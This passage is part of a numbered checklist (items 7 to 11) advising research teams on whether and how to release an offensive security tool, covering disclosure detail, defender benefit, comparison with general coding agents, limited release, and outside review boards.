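7. Which details do readers need? They may need the success rate, the cost and the conditions of the test to judge the claim. They rarely need a working exploit for a flaw that many users have not yet patched. The team can give fuller records to reviewers in private.

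Before releasing:

8. Which defenders would use the tool, and would they be able to repair what it finds? A team that cannot name any should doubt its estimate of the benefits.
9. What could an attacker do with it that a general coding agent can't already do? The team should test both on the same tasks, with more than one model, and estimate what happens when a stronger model comes out.
10. Would a smaller release give defenders most of the benefit? The team could share patches, detection rules or test results, offer the tool only to people it has checked, or publish it without the exploits.
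11. Do the outside reviewers agree to this particular release? Their approval of the project at the start is not enough, because the tool may have turned out more capable than anyone expected.

A conference's ethics committee normally sees work after it is finished, so it cannot replace these reviewers. An institutional review board can help when research involves people, but may lack the technical knowledge to judge an attack tool. Hantke and colleagues describe a proposal for federated review boards that would judge studies early. Until such boards exist, a small team and a security group at another organisation could review each other's plans.

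If the reviewers can't agree, the team should withhold the tool and set a date to reconsider, because it can't undo a release, as ARTEX's developer discovered. It can still release the tool later, once users have installed the patches or attackers have something equally good.
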